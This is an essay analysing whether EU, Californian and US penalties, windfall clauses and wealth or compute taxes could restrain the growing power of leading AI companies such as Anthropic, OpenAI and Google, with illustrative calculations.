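Four bodies of law matter most for the large American AI companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on. The services it lists include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. The EU's AI Act covers the models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. US antitrust law forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means.

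| Law | Trigger | Maximum | Time to payment | Rises with power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | a gatekeeper breaks its duties | 10% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach; up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day | 28 months from inquiry to fine in Google's case, before any appeal | only after a breach, through turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | a developer breaks its duties, such as those on documentation or serious risks | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | no fixed time; the power to fine began in August 2026 | only after a breach, through turnover |
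| SB 53 | a developer with revenue above $500 million breaks its own safety plan, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident | $1 million per violation | depends on a lawsuit by the state's attorney general | no |
| US antitrust law | a company gains or keeps a monopoly by improper conduct | court orders, up to a break-up; triple damages for private victims | almost five years from lawsuit to remedy in the Google search case | no; damages rise with the harm |

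(The AI Act also has a higher limit, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices it bans outright, such as some kinds of manipulation.)

Size matters in all four, but none of them charges a company for size alone. Size determines who has to obey the DMA and SB 53, and how much a company can be fined for a breach under the two EU laws. A company that obeys every rule can grow to any size without paying anything, and American courts have said explicitly that a monopoly is lawful if the company won it fairly. Merger control comes closest to an exception, because authorities can block a purchase that would concentrate a market even when nobody has misbehaved, but it doesn't restrain a company that grows by winning customers.

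Google's recent fines show how the strongest of these laws works in practice. The European Commission opened its inquiry in March 2024, according to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*. In July 2026 it fined the company €890 million for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers, according to Stanciuc's *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the legal maximum was about $40 billion. The fine was about a fortieth of that, or roughly one day's revenue.

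Google then had 60 days to comply and could also appeal (Rao 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). In mid-October, more than three weeks after that deadline, the Commission and Google were still discussing whether Google's changes were enough (Späthling, *EU macht Ernst*).

Appeals can take much longer than the original inquiry. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018 over its Android phone software. A court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's last main appeal in July 2026, eight years after the fine. Dir.bg's *Кои са петте най-големи глоби, налагани на технологични гиганти от ЕС*, a Bulgarian overview of the EU's largest fines on technology companies, gives this history. During an appeal, a company can give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine.

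The DMA case did change what Google does. Engadget describes a redesigned results page for Europe, with one specialised search engine at the top, two others below it, and a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants without real-time prices. Google has to share some of its traffic with rivals, but its own algorithm will decide which of them get the top places.

### A year's growth against a year's fines

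OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) by July 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had expected them to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year.

Most of the surprise came from Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from "almost $7 billion" in October 2025, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), to around $65 billion in September 2026, according to Todd, a ninefold increase in eleven months. OpenAI grew more slowly. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, up 18% on the previous quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.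 At that rate, its quarterly revenue would almost double in a year.

The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Understanding AI projected that Anthropic would take in about $4.7 billion in 2025. The AI Act's 3% cap applies to the previous year's turnover, so in 2026 the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $141 million for an ordinary breach of the rules on general-purpose models. At September's rate, Anthropic took in that much in 19 hours, and SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes.

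Part of the problem is the choice of base year. A fine based on last year's turnover roughly reflects the current size of a company that grows by 5% a year, but if a company grows ninefold in a year, that turnover figure is already far too low when the inquiry starts.

For a fairer test, suppose a slower-growing company's revenue doubles every year, from $40 billion last year to $80 billion this year. The largest fine for a first breach of the DMA would be 10% of last year's revenue, or $4 billion. The company's revenue has since grown by $40 billion, ten times the fine.

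A second illustrative calculation treats the charges more generously. Suppose that a charge removes the stated percentage of the company itself, or of its owner's fortune, and not just a percentage of one year's revenue. Suppose also that whatever is left keeps doubling every year. The last column gives the time it takes to get back to the size it had before the charge:

| Charge | Share taken | Time to regain it |
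|---|---|---|
| Minimum wealth tax in the Paris Manifesto | 2% | 11 days |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | 16 days |
| One-off billionaire tax proposed in California | 5% | 27 days |
| DMA, first breach | 10% | 8 weeks |
| DMA, repeated breach | 20% | 4 months |
| One-off levy in the Paris Manifesto | 25% | 5 months |

Even the heaviest of these would set the company back only once, and by less than half a year. To hold a fast-growing leader in place, a charge has to recur. The largest share of the leader's power that it can remove in a year, m, also has to exceed a, the rate at which the lead grows.

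If the lead grows as fast as revenue, OpenAI's 18% a quarter corresponds to an a of about 0.66 a year, and Anthropic's ninefold rise to about 2.4. Even if the Commission imposed the DMA's 20% fine every year and the 5% daily penalty all year round, m would be 0.25, below both growth rates. The delay is also far too long. At a rate of 2.4, the delay equation allows less than five months, and Google's case took 28 months before any appeal.

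These comparisons exaggerate growth, since nobody expects Anthropic to multiply its revenue by nine again, which would take it to almost $600 billion. They also understate the effect of a fine, because a company that spends everything it earns on computers and staff has to pay with money it had planned to use for growth, or ask its investors for more. A fine of 10% of revenue would wipe out two years' profit at a company with a 5% profit margin.

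Fast growth alone also doesn't show that power is concentrating. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was clearly ahead, with annualised revenue of about $20 billion. Less than a year later it trailed Anthropic in both revenue and valuation. If the largest AI company were penalised after a two-year delay, the penalty would still be punishing OpenAI for a lead it had already lost, and would have helped Anthropic. So far, competition in this market has displaced the leader faster than any of these laws could have. That may not last if AI systems begin to do most of the research that produces their successors.

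### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, but some came late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. For the first four weeks of the 20-week study, the researchers only counted the late parents. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three dollars at the time, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

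Lateness rose at the six centres with the fine and settled after a few weeks at about twice its earlier level. There was no such change at the other four centres. The six centres abolished the fine in week 17, but parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in place.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They would then have learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

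The experiment involved ten day-care centres and a very small fine, so it doesn't show how a technology company would respond to a fine of a billion euros. A company's directors probably feel less guilt towards a regulator than parents feel towards a teacher. The second explanation applies more easily to companies. Before the first fine under a new law, a company has to guess how severe the regulator will be. If that fine is a fortieth of the maximum, the company can infer that the regulator will be lenient.

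Whether a fine deters a company or becomes a cost of doing business depends on how much the company gains from the conduct. Suppose a forbidden practice earns $3 billion a year, the inquiry takes 28 months, and there is a 50% chance that the case ends in a fine. The practice earns $7 billion during the inquiry, so the fine would need to exceed $14 billion to make the practice unprofitable on average. For a company with a turnover of $80 billion, a fine of 10% of turnover is only $8 billion.

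A full year of the DMA's daily penalties costs a company at most 5% of its annual turnover, which it might willingly pay to continue a practice that brings in more. The Commission has stronger powers if it finds three breaches within eight years. It can then treat them as systematic, order changes to the structure of the business and temporarily forbid some acquisitions. A company cannot avoid those orders by paying more, but three decisions at the speed of the Google case would take a long time.

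### What a payer cannot lose

Raising fines helps only up to a point. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Shavell analysed people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. They can't lose more than they own, so they treat any larger harm as if it were equal to their assets. As a result, they take too little care and too readily engage in dangerous activities.

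A company might have $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Suppose it could remove the risk by spending $2 billion. This would be worthwhile for society, because the expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk. Raising the fine from $50 billion to $1 trillion would not change that. The precaution would be worth $2 billion only to a company with at least $200 billion to lose.

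Today's fines are far below this ceiling. According to figures cited by Asianet Newsable, investors valued Anthropic at $1.12 trillion, about 8,000 times the largest fine it could have faced in 2026 under the AI Act's 3% limit. Legislators therefore have a lot of room to raise penalties for ordinary misconduct.

Fines and levies are much less effective when the prize is power over the enforcer. Someone who gains control of a government will not have to pay its fines, so the penalty matters only if the attempt fails. Suppose the owners of a company worth $1 trillion would lose all of it in a failed attempt, and that the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. On average, they come out ahead if they value success at more than $9 trillion. The world's economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a person who wants to control its future could easily value success at more than $9 trillion.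 Prison might deter such a person more than losing money would, but it too depends on the attempt failing.

This is a good reason to stop relying on penalties well before a company could make the attempt. Shavell's argument supports rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as inspections and compulsory insurance, because they don't depend on what the company can pay afterwards.

### Charges that would rise with size

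Several proposals would charge companies or their owners for being large, whether or not they had done anything wrong. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes the one that AI researchers designed for this purpose. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The thresholds are percentages of world output, so they rise as the economy grows. An example schedule takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% of the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

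With world output at $120 trillion, the schedule gives these results:

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | nothing | 0% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $971 billion | 16% |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

The average rate rises with profit, so unlike a flat percentage, this schedule would narrow the gap between a very large company and a smaller rival. But the clause takes almost nothing until a company earns 1% of the world's output, and 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns that much.

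Such a late threshold is attractive because the promise costs little now. A company that thinks it has a tiny chance of earning trillions gives up a tiny expected amount by signing, and may gain goodwill in return. But if a company did earn 5% of world output, it would be very hard to hold to the contract.

Profit is also a weak measure of power while a company is growing. A company that spends all its earnings on new data centres reports no profit and owes nothing, though it is gaining control of resources as fast as it can. The clause also redistributes money but not control, so after giving away $971 billion, the company would still decide what its AI systems do.

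A levy on revenue would start sooner and be harder to avoid by reinvesting. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the news site Axios that governments might collect perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. At its September 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would pay almost $2 billion a year. That would raise a useful amount of money but do little to slow the company's growth. Because every company would pay the same percentage, their market shares would stay the same unless the government gave the proceeds to the smaller companies or to the public.

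A tax on computing power could take effect earlier than a tax on revenue, because a company has to build or rent computers before it can train the model that earns the money. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The rate could rise with the amount of computing power one company controls. The tax would need to count computers that the company rents or holds through subsidiaries, since otherwise the company could avoid the higher rates by splitting up its holdings. The thresholds would also need constant revision, because improving algorithms let a company get more capability from the same computers each year.

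Other campaigns seek to tax the owners. In The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026), the economist Mariana Mazzucato describes the Paris Manifesto, in which more than 100 economists, Nobel laureates and trade unionists call for a minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million. They also call for a one-off levy of around 25% to recover what the owners have not paid in the past. The levy could raise an estimated €250 billion over ten years in France alone.

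Two weeks before the summit that discussed the manifesto, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Its opponents had spent $378 million to defeat it, about what one person with $7.6 billion would have owed. For the state's billionaires as a group, the campaign was much cheaper than the tax. Savings on that scale give the targets of a wealth tax a strong financial reason to fight it. The result doesn't prove that money decided the vote, because voters may have had their own objections.

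Mazzucato concludes that taxing fortunes after they form is not enough, because by then "the money has lawyers". She wants governments to change the patents, contracts and tax rules that allow the fortunes to form. She also points out that public money paid for decades of the research behind today's language models, but the public holds no stake in the gains. If the public owned 10% of a company from the start, the value of its holding would grow exactly as fast as the company, without the annual assessments and delays of a tax. But the public's share would stay at 10%, so the stake would spread the gains from concentration without slowing it.

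### The case against heavier charges

Large charges would discourage some investment. The five biggest cloud companies spent $241 billion on data centres and other capital in 2024 and were on track to spend more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they expect to keep a return of at least 12% a year. They would build one that earns 15% untaxed, but a 30% tax on that return would leave them 10.5%, so they would not build it. Some of the lost projects would have produced cheaper medicines or better software, so customers would lose out as well as investors.

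A penalty against concentration must charge only the largest companies, which also reduces this drawback. But they are the companies most able to build the largest projects, so some of the drawback remains.

Customers may also get a worse service when a company changes it to obey the rules. Engadget reports that Google told Reuters its earlier changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and that it expected another fall. Google has an interest in making that claim, and some of the lost bookings probably went to the rival services that the law was meant to help. The loss still hurts small hotels that used to get their guests directly.

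Companies can also avoid a tax on data centres in one country by building the next one elsewhere and serving the same customers over the internet. Charges based on where the customers are, or on worldwide turnover, are much harder to escape, because the company would have to give up the market. This works for the EU, which has about 450 million people, but would work less well for a small country that a company could leave without losing much revenue.

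The most serious objection to a heavy penalty on companies in democracies is that it could make an autocracy more likely to overtake the democracies in AI. By nonplus's estimates, that is one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. To use invented numbers, a penalty that cut the risk posed by company leaders from 8% to 6% but raised the risk from autocracies by 3 percentage points would leave the world worse off.

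The strength of this objection depends on how the charge is designed. A charge that takes money from the leading company and passes it to domestic rivals need not slow a country's AI industry as a whole, whereas one that the treasury keeps probably would. The objection also assumes that the country's democratic institutions can draw on the leading company's strength. If the company's head or an ambitious president could use that strength against those institutions, a faster company is not clearly safer.

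Foreign governments may also take the companies' side. The EU fined Google despite the threat of new US tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). But an enforcer that has to weigh each fine against a possible trade war will sometimes choose a smaller fine.

### Voluntary promises, and governments that nobody taxes

The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and its main recent step was a voluntary accord. Executives of the largest companies signed it with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord describes itself as "morally binding", recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the companies' reports or can punish them. In early December, Reuters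 reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which could at least produce better information.

The accord lacks the schedule of charges and the enforcer that a penalty loop needs. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers or the president's favour, but neither loss rises predictably with the company's power, and a very powerful company needs both customers and favour less.

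Heavy taxes on AI carry a political risk even when they work as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which companies use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more economic power. Governments would need great independence to break that cycle, and a tax on AI profits could make them less independent. Ball and 80,000 Hours both warn that a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve its citizens.

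Suppose a government collects 30% of $1 trillion in annual AI profits. If a measure to limit the companies' power halved those profits, the treasury would lose $150 billion a year. The finance minister would have a strong reason to oppose the measure, even without bribes or lobbying. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens in equal shares would weaken this incentive, because the government could not spend the money. But citizens would then have a stake in high AI profits too.

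These charges don't penalize a government that is itself concentrating power. A president who works with a leading AI company can decline to fine it, and no outside authority can levy a charge on the president's government. Courts, legislatures and voters can still act, unless the president controls them too. Other states can impose tariffs or sanctions, but these hurt the whole population and have often failed to sway rulers who don't depend on its support. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government, so fines on companies address the smaller part of that risk.

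Forethought mostly recommends measures that don't rely on fines or levies. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI. They would also buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so a president who wanted to misuse it would need the cooperation of several companies. AI companies would check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with more than one institution.
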